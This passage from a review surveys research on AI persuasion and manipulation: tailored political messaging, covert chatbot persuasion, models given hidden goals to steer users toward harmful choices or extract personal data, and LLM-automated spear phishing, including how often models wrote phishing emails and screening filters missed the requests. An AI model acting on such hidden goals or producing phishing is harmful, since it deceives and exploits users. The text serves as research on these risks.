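Both models and people had more difficulty bringing about false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs. Slater and colleagues see this as a positive sign for safety because it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested. The extra difficulty probably comes from having to keep someone from seeing something, which better planning can overcome, rather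 than from reluctance to deceive.

The characters in these tasks went wherever the model sent them and never acted on their own, whereas a real guest might come back early for a coat. The researchers also told the models which beliefs to produce, so the results show what the models can do but not how likely they are to do it unprompted.

### Newer models and simple opponents

o3 dates from April 2025, and more recent models may be better at working out what someone is thinking. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play repeated games against programs that adapted to them. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted its reasoning to match increasingly sophisticated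 opponents and outperformed people.

Winning such a game does not prove that a model understands its opponent. When Sohail and colleagues told three older models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, all three earned more, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured how well a model understood its opponent separately from whether it won. The game was a form of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, played against programs that keep a readable estimate of what the other player will do next. GPT-5.4 had to infer that estimate from earlier rounds, and its answers had more than twice the squared error of always answering 50%.

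When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the true estimate instead, its share of best choices rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Scrambled estimates helped less, so the accuracy of the information mattered. This comparison covered only 54 decisions from six matches, and a simple rule might be enough to turn the opponent's expectation into a good move. Even so, o3, an older model, showed the same pattern against the rational bot in a different game.

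The two studies are compatible. With two hiding places, a player makes the same choice whether they think the opponent has a 55% or a 95% chance of going left. A model can therefore play well with poor estimates, as GPT-5 may have done. Poor estimates could matter more in a conversation, where there are many things to say and a fraudster may get only one chance.

### Training a persuader to use what it knows

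The evidence from open-ended argument is less clear. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained small models to persuade other language models on controversial topics. Before each message, the persuader listed three objections its target might have. A separate program then read the conversation and estimated how strongly the target held each one. During training, the persuader received a reward whenever its message increased the target's agreement.

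Giving this information to models without the training did little. GPT-4o shifted its target's agreement by 10.2 points out of 100 without the information and 11.7 with it. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, stayed at about 11.4 with or without it. The small model that Han and colleagues started from did slightly worse with the information. After training, it shifted agreement by 14.5 points without the information and 19.2 with it. Training with the target's actual attitudes instead of estimates produced almost the same result, so the estimates were good enough.

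Profiles may therefore be of little use to a model in an ordinary argument until someone trains it to exploit them. That training needs only a target to practise on and a score for changing the target's mind. Rewarding a sales model for completed purchases could have much the same effect if the model also saw customer records.

However, the targets were language models, and part of what the persuader learned was specific to the model it trained against. Against a Llama target it had not trained on, one of the two ToMAP persuaders did worse than a version trained without any information about the target. Human readers could usually tell from a conversation how far the target had come to agree, but that doesn't show the same arguments would have persuaded the readers.

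### What a dossier would add

Moore and colleagues offer two explanations for o3's results. They emphasise that it can persuade people without modelling their minds, which fits its success when it asked almost no questions. They add that it may be good at using a profile but poor at getting one, which fits its results against the bot. The explanations can both be true, because many people are open to a confident argument that takes little account of them, while persuading a more resistant target may require a plan.

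If the second explanation is right and a model's weakness is that it seldom finds out what someone believes and wants, anything that supplies this information removes the weakness. The information could come from an agent that compiles dossiers, a product's memory of past conversations, or people themselves as they chat freely. A safety test that gives the model no information about the person would then underestimate what the same model could do inside a product that remembers its users.

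The evidence supports the claim that models plan around what a person believes and wants when they play games with clear rules and known goals. The evidence is weaker for real persuasion. o3's gain from a profile depended on which games the researchers counted, and untrained models gained little from knowing their target's likely objections. The third premise therefore holds in a limited form. Models can plan around a person's beliefs and wants if they have accurate information about them, but they don't reliably seek that information and can often persuade without it.

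When the target in MindGames was a bot, o3 also had a profile showing exactly which facts the target lacked and how it valued each outcome. A dossier of addresses and relatives' names would seldom reveal this.

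## Whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive

The fourth premise is that a model persuades someone better by tailoring its message to the information it has about them than by using the best generic message. Testing this requires giving the same model the same task with and without information about the target. Some evidence that people cite for tailoring comes from other comparisons.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

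*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each of the 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when they faced GPT-4 with a profile than when they faced a human without one. For example, if 40% of people would have come to agree with the human, an increase of that size would raise the share to about 55%.

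The 81.2% increase combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 a profile, so it is not the gain from tailoring alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakes it for that gain, citing it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. GPT-4 without a profile raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.487, so the profile itself improved GPT-4's odds by about 48.7%.

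The original paper reported that improvement as statistically significant. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error, and the improvement is no longer significant (p = 0.07). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% reduction in the odds to a 127.6% increase, so the profile may have had no effect or helped a great deal. Human opponents did no better with a profile than without one.

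### Tests against an untailored message

Studies have found that messages matched to personality are more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than untailored ones, across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), two samples of 440 and 804 people rated ten real political ads from Facebook. They found an ad more persuasive when its predicted appeal to people open to new experiences matched their own openness. But an ad can seem persuasive without changing anyone's opinion, and the study compared well-matched ads with poorly matched ones, not with the single ad that works best overall. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted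 fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of matching ads to personality.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that whether tailoring seemed to help depended on what the tailored message was compared with. On support for NATO, GPT-4's messages moved opinions by 5.6 points when tailored to the reader's true profile, 1.0 when tailored to a false one, and 8.4 when not tailored at all. On sanctions against China, the generic message also beat the tailored one, by 11.9 points to 7.3. Messages based on nine of the reader's attributes worked no better than messages based on one.

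One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer is that GPT-4 reduces each group to its most typical member. For example, a message to a retired woman might dwell on grandchildren when she has none and worries about trade. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that their result was not conclusive and said it might be a lower bound on what AI can achieve by tailoring.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant saw six short posts for cancer charities, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and could give the charities any part of a ten-cent bonus. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or written for a very different kind of person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second,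 with 642 people, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts.

The human writers may account for some of that improvement. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, but new people wrote the human posts, and they wrote their tailored posts for readers like themselves. In both experiments, readers were about as likely to click "Like" on GPT-4.5's generic posts as on its tailored ones. This explanation is uncertain, though, because the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

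*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest test, found that tailoring produced a real but small gain in persuasion. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and in some of the experiments they also received nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. A typical conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so tailoring contributed less than a twentieth of the effect.

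Other changes increased persuasion more than tailoring did. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies increased one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9.

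| Study | Information about the target | Gain over no tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | 48.7% higher odds of agreement (not significant) |
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | More influence (significant) |
| *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* | One to nine demographic and political facts | −1.4 points (not significant) |
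| Caffier and colleagues, experiment 1 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | No significant gain in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, experiment 2 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | 2.6% of the bonus per post (significant, human and AI posts together) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion, reasons for it, up to nine other facts | 0.43 points (significant) |

The results may differ partly because the studies tailored messages to different kinds of information. A personality profile describes how someone tends to react, while age and party are only rough clues to that. Overall, though, the results suggest that tailoring adds little to AI persuasion on political questions.

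### Saying more instead of knowing more

AI can beat expert human persuaders without a profile of the target. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

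Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. The researchers also made a version of the AI reply at the debaters' speed and length, which meant waiting about 92 seconds and writing about 55 words instead of 294. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

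The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. The researchers changed speed and length together and did not vary the number of claims separately, so this is strong evidence that volume matters but doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people.

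Trying to work with the other person's perspective did not help much in these experiments. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to draw out the person's views before arguing, and others to appeal to the person's moral values. Both groups did worse than models told only to be persuasive.

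The value formula helps explain this, because a long enough generic message can include something for every type of person. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason the number of claims matters.

Suppose there are 40 arguments for a policy, and each person would be moved by only three of them, but which three varies from person to person. A persuader who picks one argument at random has a 7.5% chance of success. The chance of including at least one of the right three rises to 67% with 12 arguments and almost 100% with 37. Knowing which three matter therefore raises the chance of success by 92.5 percentage points for someone who can make only one argument, 33 points for someone who can make 12, and practically nothing for someone who can make 37.

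Real arguments are more complicated than this example, since a bad one can put people off and a long message can bore them. But the example predicts that tailoring should matter most when a persuader can't say much. The evidence is mixed. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate and may have found a large benefit from the profile, but Hackenburg and Margetts found none with messages of about 200 words. A direct test would be to give the slowed-down AI a profile and see whether it outperforms the debaters again.

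### Petitions, donations and bad advice

Persuaders often want people to act, and what changes opinions may not change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. Participants could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

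The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. In the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A model that could choose and combine strategies during the conversation was the best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points. It may have done better because it adjusted to each person, or only because it used more techniques. Either way, the small effect of tailoring on opinions may not reliably predict its effect on actions.

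The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Knowing who sympathises could therefore help a campaign choose whom to approach rather than what to say, as with Herley's scammers.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to AI and 7 pence more after talking to the canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The AI used the same strategy with everyone, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

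In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical personal problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel with a friend. Participants rated four options, some of them harmful, before and after talking with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. One version of GPT-4o gave neutral help, another had a hidden goal of steering people toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation techniques.

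In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the rates were about 60% for the manipulative versions and 28% for the neutral one according to the results section, though the neutral figure in the abstract is 36%. The list of techniques made almost no difference. More than three quarters of participants described the manipulative versions as helpful.

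These effects are large, but they don't measure tailoring, because even the neutral version had the participant's personality scores. The manipulative versions had both a hidden goal and instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, desires and vulnerabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Participants also had no money or friendships at stake, which may have made them more willing to go along with bad advice.

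### Eight weeks of covert argument

The fifth premise is that the gain holds outside the laboratory. Simon objects that a persuader there has to win people's attention first. According to Anthropic, only about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about one in 10,000.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of this objection so far in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a full-featured chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in a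 conversation. The others had an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted about 1% of votes, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

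The covert argument often didn't come up, but that explains only part of this tenfold difference. Forty per cent of the people with the covert version never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard it because of the instructions, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So the argument's absence from many conversations roughly halved the effect, and the remaining fivefold difference arose because the argument was weaker when it did come up. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

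Timing also favoured the open conversation, because its participants reported their attitudes immediately afterwards, whereas people in the covert campaign might have heard the argument weeks before reporting theirs. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times that of the covert campaign. The loss was greater in the contest with expert persuaders, where the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

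A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users might leave. Velez and colleagues found that even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely to feel the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Other limits of the experiment may have made the chatbot less persuasive. Its hidden instructions let it raise the topic only once per conversation, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade. Participants also knew that they might encounter persuasive material. The researchers note that even a small shift could matter in a close election.

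The result is strong evidence that laboratory studies overstate how much a chatbot can change political opinions in ordinary use, but it is less direct evidence about tailoring. The researchers asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. The chatbot therefore had information about many of them, but the researchers did not compare it with a version that had none. No study covered here has measured the benefit of tailoring in ordinary use. If the 0.43-point gain from personalisation shrank in the same proportion as the overall effect, it would be about 0.04 points, too small for any practical experiment to detect.

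### Thin profiles, single sessions and political topics

Supporters of the fourth premise can reply that these studies were a weak test of tailoring. Most of the models had only a few demographic facts about each person, far less than an assistant would have after a year of private conversations. They were also early models by current standards. Newer ones may make better use of personal information, though they may also write better generic messages.

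The 2025 experiments only partly address the complaint about thin profiles. People's own reasons for their opinions should be more useful than their age, yet the gain was still small. However, the models without a profile could also read what people said during the conversation, so the 0.43-point gain measures only what a profile adds to several rounds of discussion. The value of understanding someone could be much larger.

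Training a model to use personal information has not yet made it much more persuasive to people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and gave it people's opinions, reasons and other details. This too added less than a point. Han and colleagues had more success training a model to use its target's likely objections, but their targets were other language models.

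Tailoring might also work slowly, by making people trust an assistant and confide in it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Those whose model remembered earlier conversations or knew their survey answers sought advice and shared information differently from those using an unpersonalised model. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) reports that people rated individual messages encouraging exercise no better when a model fitted them to the reader's personality, but that their overall view of the system changed as they received more of these messages. Neither finding shows that people became easier to persuade. But if tailoring does lead people to confide more over time, a single-session study would miss how much this helps a patient persuader.

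Tailoring could also make dishonest arguments more effective, as El-Sayed and colleagues suggested. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that personalised its arguments was less persuasive than a plain model, and one that used made-up statistics was about as persuasive as the plain model. A system that combined the two methods was more persuasive than either alone, but it also used several models working together, which may itself have made it more persuasive.

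The choice of political topics is probably the most serious limitation. Arguments about taxes or NATO tend to move different people in similar ways, so tailoring can add little. People differ more in which bank they use, who their boss is and what they are expecting in the post. A fraudster who pretends to be someone's boss has to know who that is, because no generic message can name the right boss for everyone.

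## Phishing, scams and coaxing out secrets with AI

Tailoring a message to its target should help more in phishing (using fraudulent messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money) than in debates about taxes, because a fraudster usually has to look like someone the target already deals with.

Attackers also need fewer successes than campaigners, since one employee's password may open a whole company's network. Suppose a generic email fools 4% of staff, a tailored one fools 10%, and people respond independently. If the attacker writes to 20 people, the chance of fooling at least one is 56% with the generic email (1 − 0.96²⁰) and 88% with tailored ones. With 200 people, either kind would almost certainly fool someone. Tailoring therefore matters most to an attacker who has to reach a particular person, such as the one who approves payments, or who can't send many emails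 without somebody reporting them.

### A friend's name

In April 2005, in the classic experiment described in *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) collected friendships from social network sites and sent Indiana University students an email that seemed to come from a friend. The email linked to a page that asked for their university password, although its address clearly wasn't the university's. Of 487 students, 349 (72%) entered a valid username and password. Another 94 received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address, and 15 of them (16%) entered valid details.

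The researchers knew little about the students except who was friends with whom. They did not know what any student believed or feared, and relied on people's trust in their friends. In another version, a coding error garbled the message so that it was addressed to someone else and seemed to come from the student reading it. It still fooled 139 of 260 people.

The 56-point gap probably overstates what tailoring adds, because other generic senders can be more persuasive than an unknown student. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. Writing that email required knowing only that the recipients were cadets. Following a link is a smaller step than entering a password, so the 80% rate is not directly comparable with the Indiana results. The Indiana researchers had also picked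 students who revealed a lot about themselves online.

### A different email for every target

Language models can automate the research on each target as well as the writing. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a system that, without human help, looked up each target online, wrote a profile and emailed the person. They tested it on 101 volunteers recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had stated their affiliation and field. The system's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets and described the wrong person for 4%.

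The AI system's emails got 54% of recipients to click a link, or 56% when a person could correct the emails first. An ordinary spam email got 12% to click, which was three people in a small group.

A better comparison is with a fourth group, who received an email written by human experts and also clicked 54% of the time. The experts sent everyone in this group the same email, an invitation to join research projects in any discipline. Researching each target therefore did no better than fitting one message to students and researchers in general. But each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 points. The experts may also have written so well that they hid a benefit from the profiles. Heiding and colleagues expect the experts' email to do worse in a larger, more varied group, as the value formula implies. *Evaluating Large Language Models'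 Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a later version of the paper, gives the same click rates.

Early large-scale tests compared AI-written phishing emails with human-written ones, not tailored emails with generic ones. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), for example, covered about 9,000 university employees and found that AI-written emails could match human-written ones.

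The best test of tailored phishing so far is a field experiment by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training and counted clicks. A web search found public information about 4,010 of them, and most of these people received an email that language models had written using that information. The other employees received a generic email, either a password reset request adapted from earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

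The paper reports that tailoring raised the click rate from 3.9% to 10.0%. But most of the people who received generic emails had no public information about them, and they may differ in other ways, such as how often they read their email. The researchers also sent the generic emails to a random sample of people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. Among people with public information, 10.4% clicked on a tailored email (330 of the 3,177 delivered), 6.8% on the AI-written generic one (18 of 264) and 4.9% on the password request (14 of 283). The click rate for tailored emails was 3.6 percentage points higher than for the better generic email, a relative increase of about half. If tailoring made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, by a standard test.

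A security researcher did much better with the same information. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 randomly chosen people and two minutes writing each email. Of the 99 people whose emails arrived, 24 (24%) clicked, which is 17 percentage points more than for the better generic email. The public information therefore helped a lot when used well, but the models used it poorly. These were small models that an attacker could run privately, much weaker than the best models of 2026. Heiding and colleagues matched human experts with a stronger model, so a current one would probably come closer to the researcher's 24%.

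The topic of the emails may explain some of these gains. The tailored emails offered things like conferences and collaborations, which may interest academics more than a survey or a password reset, even if the email doesn't mention their work. Sending the same invitations without the personal details would have separated the effect of the topic from the effect of the tailoring.

Having more information about a person did not help the models. The third of targets with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of tailored emails and about 5.5% of generic ones, while the other targets clicked on more than 12% of tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues found that when a profile was long, the models tended to paraphrase it and lose the concrete details. But the differences they measured were small, and people with long web pages may get so many conference invitations that they ignore them.

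This experiment also supports the fifth premise, because the emails went to real employees at work. The gain from tailoring was smaller than the headline figure, but there was still a gain outside the laboratory. However, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, and a click is only the first step toward a theft. But the employees had received a warning about phishing a week before the first emails, which probably reduced clicks.

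### Which details make an email believable

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) varied how much GPT-4o was told about the person it was writing to. The researchers asked 180 US workers for details about their jobs and had the model write eight emails for each. Emails at the first level used only the person's workplace. The second level added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project. The share of people who said they would open the link was 31.9% at the first level, about 36% at the second and third, and 43.0% at the fourth.

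These are stated intentions, and participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so the differences between levels are more informative than the percentages themselves. Ratings of how convincing the emails were also rose, from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100.

Most of the gain seems to have come from the coworker's name. Of the 358 emails at the highest level, 300 mentioned the coworker, and people said they would open the link in 47% of those. The totals imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58, which is lower than for emails that used only the workplace. GPT-4o chose when to mention the coworker, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the pattern fits the Indiana result, in which a friend's name accounted for most of the effect.

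Wrong details made people suspicious. One participant noticed a request for lesson plans, which they never write, and others said the supposed sender would have phoned or used the office chat. Since the participants had supplied the facts themselves, an attacker working from web searches would probably make more mistakes like these.

Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email also fell from 37% to 28% as the tailoring became more detailed, while more people would just delete it. One report can lead a company to warn all its staff, so fewer reports could help an attacker even when the email fails.

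Public social media can supply some of the same details. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write nearly 18,000 emails based on posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. Seventy people who did not own the accounts then rated a sample of either these emails or real phishing emails from an industry database. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI-written emails scored 2.75 for suspiciousness and the real phishing emails 4.44. People who saw the AI-written emails found them slightly less suspicious than genuine office emails. The researchers did not send any of the AI-written emails.

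This comparison can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of good writing, because about half of the real phishing emails did not read naturally. The raters also could not tell which details were false, though the target might have. The AI-written emails contained between 17 and 50 names of people, places and similar things, most of them invented, and only one or two details from the target's posts.

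The studies differ a good deal in what they measured and what they compared tailored messages with.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison message | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | Entered a valid password | 16% (invented stranger) | 72% (friend's name) |
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicked | 54% (one expert email for the group) | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, people with public information | Clicked | 6.8% (AI-written generic email) | 10.4% (by AI), 24.2% (by hand) |
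| Francia and colleagues | Said they would click | 31.9% (workplace only) | 43.0% (most detail) |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | Suspicion, from 1 to 5 | 4.44 (real phishing) | 2.75 |

The fourth premise has better support here than in political persuasion. The clearest evidence is the emails written by hand, which show that information about a target can help an attacker far more than it helped the models in that experiment.

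### How existing defences fared

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for phishing emails, but Heiding and colleagues point out that only the sender's intentions distinguish a good phishing email from a legitimate one. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested 1,750 malicious requests on GPT-4, which wrote the email 82% of the time. Three openly available models that developers use to screen requests for harm caught 0%, 12% and 19% of the requests with their default settings.

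Detection rose to between 84% and 96% after the researchers described the warning signs of a malicious request to the screening models. But the description closely matched how the researchers had built their malicious requests, so an attacker who used different methods might evade detection more often.

Screening emails as they arrive avoids relying on the company that runs the model. The German university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the researchers' test. Language models may do better. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is too few to show that the model would be safe to use as a filter. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance (0.9¹⁸) of flagging none of the 18, and it would wrongly flag about five emails a day for someone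 who gets 50 legitimate ones.

### Chatbots that draw people out

An attacker who can't find a fact online can try to get it from the target. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of 12 chatbots and measured what each person disclosed. Some chatbots were ordinary, and the others had hidden instructions to collect personal information. One kind of these asked for it openly, another gave useful answers first, and a third also offered sympathy, stories about other people and promises of confidentiality.

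The chatbots with hidden instructions collected significantly more information than the ordinary ones. The sympathetic approach worked best, though the researchers had expected that offering help in exchange for information would. People also thought the sympathetic approach was hardly riskier than an ordinary chatbot, much as sources who faced Scharff's tactics underestimated how much they had given away. Larger models collected more information than smaller ones without seeming much more intrusive.

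This matters for the third premise because the model o3 seldom asked its targets anything in the MindGames experiments. In this study, instructions were enough to make much weaker models ask questions, and people answered them. The study did not test whether anyone could use the answers to exploit the participants, who may have trusted the chatbot because it was part of a research project.

Romance-baiting scams, which are romance frauds built around a fake investment, combine this kind of questioning with theft. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested the trust-building part by having 22 people exchange messages with two partners for a week. The participants believed that both partners were human, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% (about ten people) complied with its requests, compared with 18% (about four)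 for the human operators.

Each participant dealt with both partners, so differences between participants can't explain the result, but the sample was very small. The experiment also compared a model with people, rather than a model that remembers what someone has confided with one that doesn't. The model may have won trust just by being patient and always replying kindly. The experiment is therefore evidence that AI can sustain a long deception, but it provides little evidence of how much tailoring contributes.

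Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them. Most of what a fraudster says in the early weeks would be harmless coming from a real friend.

### Who becomes worth attacking

In the earlier example, cutting the cost of tailoring from $30 to ten cents made it worthwhile to study people who are much less likely to pay. The lower cost also makes people with less money worth attacking. If tailoring raises the chance that a particular person loses money by one in a thousand, an attacker who spends $30 on it must be able to take $30,000 from that person to break even, while one who spends ten cents needs to take only $100.

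| Cost of tailoring, per person | Smallest payout that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $30 | $30,000 |
| $1 | $1,000 |
| 10 cents | $100 |

If the cost of studying a person falls from $30 to ten cents, almost anyone with a bank account becomes worth a scammer's effort, not just company directors and people with large savings.

AI has already made phishing emails cheaper to produce. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a target and write an email by hand, while their system did both for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of their automated emails at about three cents each.

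Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They had no good figures for how often a click leads to a theft, so they used a typical rate from legitimate online marketing, 2.35%, and assumed that each victim loses $136. Applied to the German experiment, these assumptions make the models' 3.6-point advantage over the generic email worth about 11 cents per target, nearly four times what the email cost. The security researcher's handwritten emails fooled far more people but would have been less profitable. Their 17-point advantage is worth 56 cents per target, but took seven minutes of skilled work, which comes to $4.77 an hour. That is less than the average Russian wage of $5.47 that Heiding and colleagues use for cheap labour.

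An attacker also has to build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,000. They estimate that the attacker would break even after emailing about 10,000 people if more than half of them click, as their volunteers did. At the German university's click rate of 10.4%, breaking even would take about 84,000 people. Building such a system has probably become cheaper since 2024, as models have become better at writing software. But Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that profits may shrink as people and companies adapt.

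Long scams have other costs that a language model doesn't remove. In one division of a scam compound in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% worked on making contact and building trust. The other 13% managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology. If software replaced the whole first group, and everyone cost the same to employ, staff costs per victim would fall about eightfold, a large saving but far smaller than the drop from half an hour's work to four cents.

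### What criminals use AI for

Gressel and colleagues provide some of the best evidence from real crime. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had been low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers conclude that these operations already use language models widely.

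The uses they describe include translating messages, automating first contact and faking faces on video calls. These let an operation reach more people in more languages and use more convincing fake identities, but none of them requires a model of what a particular victim believes or wants.

The workers gathered that information themselves. One survivor said that workers had to learn each target's age, job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. Like Herley's scammers, they first used what they knew to choose whom to pursue. They later used it to build trust by mirroring the target's interests and values. Another survivor described copying and pasting scripted dialogue, but also being trained in personality types and in providing "emotional value". These operations therefore already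 collect the information an AI system would need to tailor its messages, and their staff could supply it.

Few phishing emails in circulation seem to be tailored to their recipients. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,000 emails reported to an industry database since September 2023 and had language models classify them. The models labelled about two thirds as spear phishing but judged only 8.6% of those to be personalised, so they probably overcounted spear phishing. A database of reported emails may also miss the best-tailored ones, since people in Francia and colleagues' survey were less inclined to report emails that contained more detail about the recipient.

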